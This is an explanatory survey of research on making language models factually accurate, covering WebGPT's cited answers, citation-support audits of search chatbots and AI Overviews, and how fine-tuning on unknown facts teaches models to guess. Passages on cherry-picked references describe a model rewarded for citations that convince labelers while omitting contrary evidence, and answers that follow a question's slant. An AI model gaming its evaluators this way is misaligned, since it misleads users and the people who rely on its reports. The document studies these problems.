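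Nakano and colleagues expected references to make feedback more accurate, because claims can be technical or vague, and comparing a claim with a passage is much easier than investigating it from scratch. They also expected less noisy feedback, because they could give labelers a clearer procedure. References also let users check an answer themselves, and anyone can inspect the steps the model took to find the references.

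There is little evidence on whether references reduce noise in the labels. WebGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labelers, who had no references for most of their work. The tasks were too different for this comparison to settle the question, and Nakano and colleagues did not report how often labelers agreed about the same answers without references.

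The exemption for common knowledge also leaves a gap, because a misconception that labelers share can pass as common knowledge.

OpenAI trained the reward model only on labelers' overall choice in each comparison. For most of the project, it made every other step optional in 90% of comparisons. Training on some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy. The labels used for training therefore didn't show whether an answer had lost because of an unsupported claim, a weak source or clumsy writing.

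### Imitation, reinforcement learning and the best of 64 answers

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. It then used the reward model for reinforcement learning and for rejection sampling, also called best-of-*n*, which involved no further training. In rejection sampling, the imitation model researched and answered the same question up to 64 times, and OpenAI kept the answer that the reward model scored highest.

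Labelers preferred the largest model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers after imitation alone 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with choosing the best of 64 answers was little better than choosing the best of 64 alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference. Selection uses far more computing power for each question. It also lets the model visit many more websites and then judge what it found, which helps when search results are unpredictable. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and selection, so its scores may have been less reliable for answers produced by reinforcement learning.

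On the reward model's scale, winning 68% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by only about 0.13 points, so collecting more demonstrations would have been a slow way to get the same improvement.

Labelers preferred the best-of-64 model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates its demonstrators would not be expected to win more than half the time. They noted that such a model could still do so by being more consistent, since imitation can average out individual demonstrators' mistakes.

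OpenAI said in its announcement that the model and the demonstrators had a similar level of factual accuracy, so the 56% does not mean that the model was more accurate. Feedback must therefore have improved mainly other qualities that labelers cared about, such as coherence or usefulness.

OpenAI also had contractors compare the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, and they preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the references, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. They considered this result less meaningful than the 56%. Without references, the contractors had difficulty checking facts, and the difference in style could reveal which answer came from Reddit. Many Reddit questions had also received only a few low-effort answers.

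### True answers and unreliable pages

On TruthfulQA, the largest WebGPT model gave true answers to 75% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 54%, well below how people scored. All three sizes of WebGPT did better than every GPT-3 model on both measures. Unlike with GPT-3, the share of true and informative answers rose with model size.

Human judges scored WebGPT's answers and an automatic judge scored GPT-3's, so the comparison is not exact. OpenAI also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which removed any false claims after that point. This left about 3% of the answers empty, and they counted as true but uninformative.

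Nakano and colleagues picked two examples to show a success and a failure. When asked about smashing a mirror, WebGPT avoided GPT-3's superstition and replied that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you for doing it on purpose. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, while GPT-3 had declined to comment.

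The wish example shows that a quotation can support a false answer. Some web pages claim that wishes come true, and a labeler who checks only whether the passage matches the claim would accept an answer that quotes one of them. To reject it, the labeler must decide that the page is unreliable, which requires some knowledge of the subject or the publisher. Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT quoted such pages because TruthfulQA's trick questions differed from the ELI5 questions it had trained on. They suggested adding trick questions to the training data and paying close attention to how labelers rate sources.

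References also did not solve the problem of measuring hallucination. The researchers believed that WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labelers found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. They based their belief on earlier research, in which retrieving documents reduced hallucination, and on WebGPT's accuracy, which was about the same as its demonstrators'. Its remaining false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

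A smaller experiment did use ground-truth labels, from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to give short answers to these questions, once without WebGPT's output and once with it. WebGPT's output raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5% overall, and from 39.0% to 52.4% on questions that did not overlap with the training set. This version of WebGPT was trained only on demonstrations, not comparisons. Much of WebGPT's factual advantage may therefore come from looking things up, a skill that imitation can teach, rather than from labelers' preferences.

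### Cherry-picked references

Nakano and colleagues raised the main objection to their own method, which is that it rewards a model for finding references that labelers will find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence. An answer can mislead even when every quotation is genuine and every claim matches its quotation, because the model has left out the contrary evidence. A labeler who sees only the chosen passages cannot notice this. OpenAI's announcement concluded that citing sources would eventually not be enough for evaluating factual accuracy, because a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick. The researchers hoped that debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides, would help.

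The WebGPT researchers saw early signs of the problem in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. To study this, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The affirming question about sunflowers, for example, asked how sunflowers track the sun across the sky. Questions that took the false belief for granted tended to get inaccurate answers more often, although the researchers called the evidence only suggestive because the sample was small. The wording had no clear effect on whether WebGPT endorsed the belief. All three models rejected the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models.

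DeepMind's GopherCite, a similar system, had the same weakness. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had raters mark whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Raters judged the answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of ELI5 questions. When the model declined to answer the third of the questions where its reward model was least confident, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

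GopherCite's raters were told to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. They could therefore reject an answer backed by a misleading quotation, but only on subjects they knew about. On TruthfulQA, Menick and colleagues found that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". GopherCite sometimes chose misleading passages even from authoritative sources, so restricting a model to reputable websites would not fully solve the problem.

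More recent systems also tend to give one side of an argument. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (August 2025) put 168 debate questions to commercial search chatbots and "deep research" systems, which browse at length and write cited reports. One question was why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. The researchers called an answer one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Depending on the system, 55% to 95% of the deep research answers were one-sided. In one example, GPT-5's deep research mode took whichever side the question's wording favoured.

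Nakano and colleagues feared this pattern, but the audit does not show that training on labelers' preferences caused it. A question about why something is impossible calls for reasons on one side, and a search engine given the same words will tend to return pages that take that side.

### Which sources to trust, and how much readers trust citations

OpenAI had to decide what makes a source reliable, which claims are too obvious to need one, and how to weigh accuracy against coherence. Nakano and colleagues described these as difficult judgment calls and did not expect everyone to agree with their choices. WebGPT seemed to learn little of this nuance, but the researchers expected such decisions to matter more as models improved.

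They also worried that people might rely on WebGPT's answers too much. It made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made its answers look more authoritative. Later experiments support this concern. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants reported more trust when an answer had citations, even if the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, although people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check. A large experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) also found that links and citations increased trust, even when they were incorrect or made up.

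This affects training as well as use, because developers can train a reward model on users' choices. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two models with search access. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a smaller sample, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry model of users' preferences, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. These correlations do not prove that the citations caused the preference, but a reward model fitted to such votes could learn to score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one.

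Researchers judging answers about scientific literature behave differently. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, found that they preferred relevant citations that were correctly attached to claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 12,000 of SciArena's comparisons and found that the researchers slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, drawn from a wider range of sources. Preferences about citations therefore depend a great deal on who is judging and whether they open the sources.

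Hou and colleagues also tested four language models as judges, since developers often use models in place of human labelers. All four favoured answers with more varied citations, and did so more strongly than the human researchers, even though the models could not open the cited sources. Such a judge can reward an answer for looking well sourced without checking its sources.

### How often citations support their claims

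By 2026 many widely used chatbots and search engines gave cited answers, and researchers had begun to measure how often the cited sources supported those answers. Their results vary widely, partly because they count different things.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to WebGPT's original design. They asked 14 models 222 clinical questions, gave them relevant sections of four medical guidelines, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation matched the text exactly, and a language model judged whether it fully supported the claim.

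| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

*The last column adds claims for which the researchers found a fully supporting quotation in the guideline sections the model had read.*

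Most of the models quoted accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of the claim, and the guidelines fully supported most of its claims once the researchers looked for a better passage, so its low score does not mean that most of its claims were false or invented. But references are meant to let labelers confirm claims, and a labeler who saw only a partly supporting quotation could not have confirmed the whole claim.

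Results are often worse when a model has to find its own sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing cited research reports from the web. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the cited page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, according to a language model acting as judge. When the limit on tool calls, such as searches, was raised from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

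The scoring method may exaggerate these failures. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and it judged each source separately. So a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could fail on both. Models that read more pages may write more such sentences, which could explain part of the decline.

Other tests of research systems gave different figures. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues summarised citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, with GPT-5's deep research mode at 79%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 difficult research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. A citation accuracy figure therefore means little without the questions and scoring rules behind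 it.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, reach far more people. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected about 7,500 of them in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. About 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed about the remaining 1.4%.

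The true rate could be lower, because the researchers could not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the cited sources was largely unrelated to how well they supported the claims, so citing more credible websites would not be enough to fix the unsupported claims.

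The same data look worse when counted by answer. 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. This difference in counting also helps explain some of the more alarming figures from other studies. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and others in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked full support.

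The AI company Oumi tested whether Google's AI Overviews were accurate and, separately, whether the linked pages supported them, in an analysis that The New York Times reported. Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with known answers. According to Search Engine Land, 85% of the AI Overviews were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

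The story, which the Miami Herald reprinted, uses the opening of the Bob Marley Museum as an example. One link led to a travel blog with only inexact information, and another led to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987 as the year the museum was founded. A reader could not have confirmed an exact date from those two pages.

Truth and support can therefore move in opposite directions. A labeler who rejected every answer without full support would have rejected more than half of Google's correct answers in February. One who accepted every supported answer would also have accepted the claim about wishes. Some support is missing because of poor citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots often draw on search results they do not cite. It also found claims that were not supported by any page the search returned, which may have come from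 the model's memory.

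## Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

WebGPT's demonstrators quoted web pages, and the model received the quotations before it wrote an answer. In most SFT demonstrations, the demonstrator answers from memory or from research that the model never sees, so the model has to produce the same answer from what it learned in pretraining. If the model never learned the fact, even a correct demonstration can teach it to make things up.

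### How a true answer can teach guessing

Schulman (2023) argued in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised learning is not enough to prevent hallucination. In a note written the same month, Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained Schulman's argument in more detail and added to it. The idea goes back at least to Leo Gao's 2021 post "Behavior cloning is miscalibrated", where "miscalibrated" means that a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which tested the idea, also cites Gao's post.

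Goldberg's argument concerns training a model on a question paired with its correct answer. If the model knows the answer, training on the pair encourages it to use what it knows, and this habit should carry over to other questions. If the model doesn't know the answer, it may just memorise the pair, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful. Or it may learn a more general lesson, which can only be to produce a plausible answer without knowing whether it is true.

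The SFT loss favours this guessing. Suppose a demonstration gives the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives the right one a probability of 1/365, for a loss of about 5.9. A model that answers "I don't know" 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of about 10.5. Training therefore pushes the more candid model towards guessing, even though the demonstration is true.

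Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered teaches it to withhold the answer. Goldberg raised this possibility for open models trained to imitate the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, a common practice in 2023. The open model probably knows a different set of facts, so it may learn to make up answers to questions that only the GPT model could answer, and to withhold answers it knows but the GPT model did not.

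The argument applies only to questions the model must answer from memory, not to tasks such as summarising a supplied article or writing a story.

### A hundred demonstrations

Suppose a developer collects 100 correct demonstrations from someone who knows all the answers, and the model already knows 60 of them. Those 60 demonstrations teach the model to state what it knows, but the other 40 teach it to answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

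Now suppose the demonstrator knows 70 of the answers and honestly writes "I don't know" for the other 30. If what the demonstrator knows has nothing to do with what the model knows, the demonstrations divide like this:

| | Model knows the answer (60) | Model does not know it (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator gives the answer (70) | 42 teach it to state what it knows | 28 teach it to guess |
| Demonstrator writes "I don't know" (30) | 18 teach it to withhold an answer | 12 teach it to admit ignorance |

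Every demonstration is honest and every stated answer is true, but 46 of the 100 demonstrations teach the wrong habit. The real number would probably be lower, because people and models tend to know the same famous facts. If the demonstrator knew all 60 facts that the model knows and ten more, only the demonstrations of those ten would teach the wrong habit.

If the demonstrator looked up the 30 missing answers, that would remove the cases of withholding but raise the cases of guessing from 28 to 40. To write the right demonstration every time, the demonstrator would have to know which 60 answers the model knows.

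Goldberg concluded that developers need to score answers that the model itself produces and penalize wrong ones, because invented answers will usually score badly whatever the model knows. Reinforcement learning cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so Goldberg suggested using some SFT to introduce the phrase, but warned that the model might then overuse it.

### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

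Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, made a more specific prediction about what a model says when it doesn't know. A training question is unfamiliar if it involves things the pretrained model knows little about. The model then has difficulty connecting the question to its answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess" and define it as

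$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\, D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training signal for question $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. The distribution $P$ has to be the same for every question. In SFT, the best $P$ gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution when given an unfamiliar question.

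They tested the prediction mainly on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. One experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the correct letters were spread evenly over all four options. For a second model, the correct letters were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved towards half B and half C.

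The TriviaQA experiment tested whether the same mechanism could teach a model to abstain. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models:

| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
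| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The random version is a control that shows that adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough. In the example of 100 demonstrations, relabeling 40 at random would attach "I don't know" to about 24 questions the model can answer and leave the original answers on about 24 it can't. The model would learn how often to abstain, but not which questions to abstain on.

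Reinforcement learning produced similar defaults. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess might be right. When abstaining had no penalty, it increasingly abstained. The training method alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model makes things up.

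These experiments support the part of Schulman's argument that concerns questions the model cannot answer. They provide less evidence about the many questions on which a model has partial knowledge, a gap that Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also fine-tuned each model for a single task, whereas a chatbot learns from many kinds of demonstration at once.

### New facts that displace old ones

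Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the harm from unfamiliar answers occurred when the model memorised them, which Goldberg had thought would be harmless.

They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short questions such as where a place is located or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew beforehand, they asked it each question with ten different sets of sample questions. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classified the fact as unknown. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the amount of data the same.

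The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had memorised all the examples, and having the unknown ones in the data lowered its test accuracy.

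Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown to the model. Accuracy on all test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end of training, and accuracy on questions that the pretrained model had consistently answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the datasets, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the model memorised more unknown facts. It dropped by about 0.8 points when memorised unknown facts made up another 10% of the training data, while the same share of known facts raised it by about 0.7 points.

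Accuracy also fell on types of questions that were not in the training data. For example, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give ungrounded answers.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the fall in accuracy and found a better explanation for it. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93% while it learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised the new facts. Accuracy did not fall in a model trained only on known facts.

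Kaplan and colleagues then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. Names that were part word and part code had an effect in between. The model knew nothing about any of these places beforehand, so a habit of answering without knowledge should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in each case.

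New facts therefore seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. After the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it is more likely to say that Milan is in Greece too.

This result weakens the case that a learned habit of guessing caused Gekhman and colleagues' findings, but it does not refute Schulman. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They did not test whether a model guesses or abstains on questions it never knew, which Kang and colleagues measured in their TriviaQA experiment. A model might also learn to guess about codes without learning to guess about cities. Both effects could occur in the same model, and they would need different remedies.

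Self-distillation worked best for reducing the loss of known facts. It adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself, much as the KL penalty in RLHF does. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that move information between words, let the model learn the question format and keep its old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. Neither method teaches a model to say that it doesn't know.

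### Evidence from ordinary demonstrations

Developers rarely fine-tune on lists of isolated facts, so it matters whether ordinary demonstrations have similar effects. In *FLAME* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on answers written by people and asked it for biographies. The fine-tuned model scored 44.7 on FActScore, an automated measure that splits a text into claims and checks each one. The pretrained model scored 53.1 when given five sample biographies to follow. Training on answers the pretrained model had generated itself produced more factual biographies than training on the human answers, but the resulting model followed instructions slightly less well.

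The human answers may have contained mistakes, and the model trained on them also seemed to write longer answers, so unfamiliar facts may not explain the whole drop. Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment that makes mistakes a less likely explanation. A model learned either from answers that a pretrained model wrote from memory or from answers that the pretrained model wrote using retrieved documents. The model was less factual when it learned from the answers based on documents. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the documents introduced facts the model didn't know.

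Kaplan and colleagues found a smaller effect with Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. After 15,000 training examples, ordinary SFT left accuracy on facts the model had known 7.4 points below its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. Some developers already take this problem into account. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta tried to keep Llama 3's fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

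### R-Tuning and the need for two labels

If a model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with such questions in training, developers can choose those answers. In R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and others proposed in 2023, the model first answers every training question, and the developer compares its answers with reference answers. The developer keeps the reference answers to questions the model got right, labels the rest with "I don't know" or another expression of uncertainty, and then runs ordinary SFT.

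Gekhman and colleagues tried the same kind of relabeling on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. The model became much more accurate on the questions it chose to answer, and further training no longer reduced that accuracy:

| Training data | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, stopped early | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
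| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Original answers, full training | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, full training | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

*The last two columns follow from the two before them.*

With early stopping, relabeling removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 correct ones per 100 questions. A user looking for medical information would probably accept that tradeoff, but someone playing a trivia game might prefer the guesses.

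The procedure needs two labels for every training question, one for what is true and one for whether the model knows it. The reference answer supplies the truth label, and comparing the model's answer with the reference supplies the knowledge label. An error in the reference therefore corrupts both:

| | Model's answer matches the reference | Model's answer differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
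| Reference is right | It learns to state a fact it knows | It learns to admit ignorance |
| Reference is wrong | It learns to repeat a falsehood it already believes | It may learn to withhold the truth |

A developer without reference answers could check whether the model gives the same answer each time, but this measures the model's confidence rather than its knowledge. A model that always says a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck would pass this check, and R-Tuning would then train it to keep giving that answer. Relabeling with "I don't know" is therefore easiest for trivia, where references are plentiful, and hardest for questions that people cannot answer either.

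A knowledge label applies to only one model, so a developer who moves to a new pretrained model can reuse the references but has to measure the model's knowledge again. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to label their dataset. Knowledge is also a matter of degree, and the cutoff for counting a fact as "known" affects the result. Training only on facts that the model always got right gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on facts that it got right with some prompts but not others. Training on the less certain facts taught the model to use knowledge that it could not recall reliably. A developer who set too strict a cutoff would replace the answers in these useful examples with "I don't know".

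### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar claims

Long answers are harder to relabel because the model may know only some of the facts in them, such as half of those in a biography. Replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would discard the facts it does know. A better demonstration would keep those facts and leave out the rest, but writing one for every prompt would be expensive.

Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for long answers instead, with a reward model to judge whether each claim was true. But a reward model is also a fine-tuned language model, and it falls back on a default rating when the material is unfamiliar. In a test on short answers, they trained one reward model on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct and another on data in which every unfamiliar answer was wrong. As test questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly rated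 all answers as correct, and the second rated them all as wrong.

They reasoned that overrating a detail does more harm than underrating it. If the reward model rates an invented detail as true, reinforcement learning trains the language model to add more like it, whereas the language model merely leaves out a true detail that is rated too low.

The researchers trained a reward model to err towards doubt, which they called conservative, using answers from Llama 2 7B, the same pretrained model it was built on. Because the reward model and the model that wrote the answers started with the same knowledge, the answers were mostly wrong on subjects unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learned to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could contain true facts that Llama 2 could not recognise. The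 labels for both reward models came from FActScore, with 2 points added for each true fact and 3 subtracted for each false one.

Kang and colleagues then trained models to write biographies and describe the plots of films and books. They began each model's training with SFT on the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles.

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot descriptions |
|---|---|---|
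| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model did better because it stated fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer and nearly right.

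FActScore both labeled the training data and measured the results, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes, and the gains could look somewhat larger than they were. The method still needs 10,000 truth labels for each reward model on each task, though this is far fewer than checking every answer during reinforcement learning would require. The subjects were also ones an automated fact-checker could look up.

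### Demonstrations that are wrong

The demonstrations discussed so far have mostly been true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that SFT on "erroneous human supervision" can leave a model worse than before fine-tuning. Their evidence is an experiment by Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) in *Critique Fine-Tuning*.

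Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites, about two-thirds of it mathematics. Language models had extracted and rewritten the answers, and nobody had checked them, so the errors can't all be attributed to people. A large share of the answers were wrong, though the paper is inconsistent about how many. It says that more than half were wrong, but also reports that GPT-4o judged about 56% of them correct.

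They fine-tuned three models with 7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests:

| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT on the unchecked answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT on answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
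| Training on GPT-4o's critiques of the unchecked answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on unchecked answers made all three models worse, and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost half its score. GPT-4o's own answers are the most useful comparison because they covered the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.6 points higher when trained on them than on the unchecked answers, though part of that gap could come from clearer explanations as well as fewer errors. Even the answers that GPT-4o approved lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 85.4 to 70.8, so something besides wrong answers could also hurt it.

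But style probably doesn't explain everything. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, models got worse when researchers corrupted the function of the training answers but not when they corrupted only the form.

The last row of the table shows that wrong answers can be useful if a model learns to criticise them instead of copying them. This worked because GPT-4o, a stronger model that could often identify the wrong answers, wrote the critiques and in effect labeled the errors.

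Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied the case where no such evaluator is available. They trained larger language models on flawed demonstrations written by small ones, in mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The larger models became more accurate than the small ones, but much less accurate than correct demonstrations would have made them. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who compared each model with its own earlier performance, not its teacher's.

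After SFT, Ye and colleagues took the usual next step of training on comparisons, using DPO. This helped when the comparisons were always correct. When small models also made the comparisons, DPO added little or nothing, and sometimes made the results worse. A weak penalty for moving away from the SFT model let DPO exploit errors in the comparisons, but a strong one prevented it from correcting what the model had learned from bad demonstrations.

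They instead used the comparisons to repair the demonstrations. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the questions in the other half. An evaluator then chose between the original demonstration and the new answer, and they trained a new model on the updated set. The data should improve as long as the evaluator picks the better answer more than half the time. This worked better than DPO in all four of their tests with small models as evaluators.

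When the experiment was repeated with people, they wrote 1,000 demonstrations in one to two minutes each without looking anything up. One person, asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method, described it as a natural forest missing from maps. Another person later replaced that answer with the model's correct one. Repairing the demonstrations again worked better than DPO, although the tasks were easy enough that people's comparisons seemed fairly reliable even when made in a hurry.

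When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with the models' answers without consulting an evaluator, performance fell on every task. The models' answers were often better than the demonstrations, but the method still needed an evaluator to choose between them.

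## TruthRL: rewards computed from known answers

A developer who has the correct answer to every training question does not need labelers to compare the model's answers. A verifier, which can be a simple program or another language model, checks each answer against the correct one and assigns a reward. This reward tracks correctness much more closely than human approval does. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how truthful a model can become when trained this way, and how much that depends on the reward for saying "I don't know".

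### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

TruthRL gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with a binary reward, which gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining.

A language model served as the verifier. In one example, such a judge checked an answer to the question of how many times Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer was that Lizzo had never won it, and the judge accepted the model's answer of 0, which a rule that looked for matching words would have rejected. The judge was told to always treat the reference as correct, so an error in the reference would cause an error in the reward.

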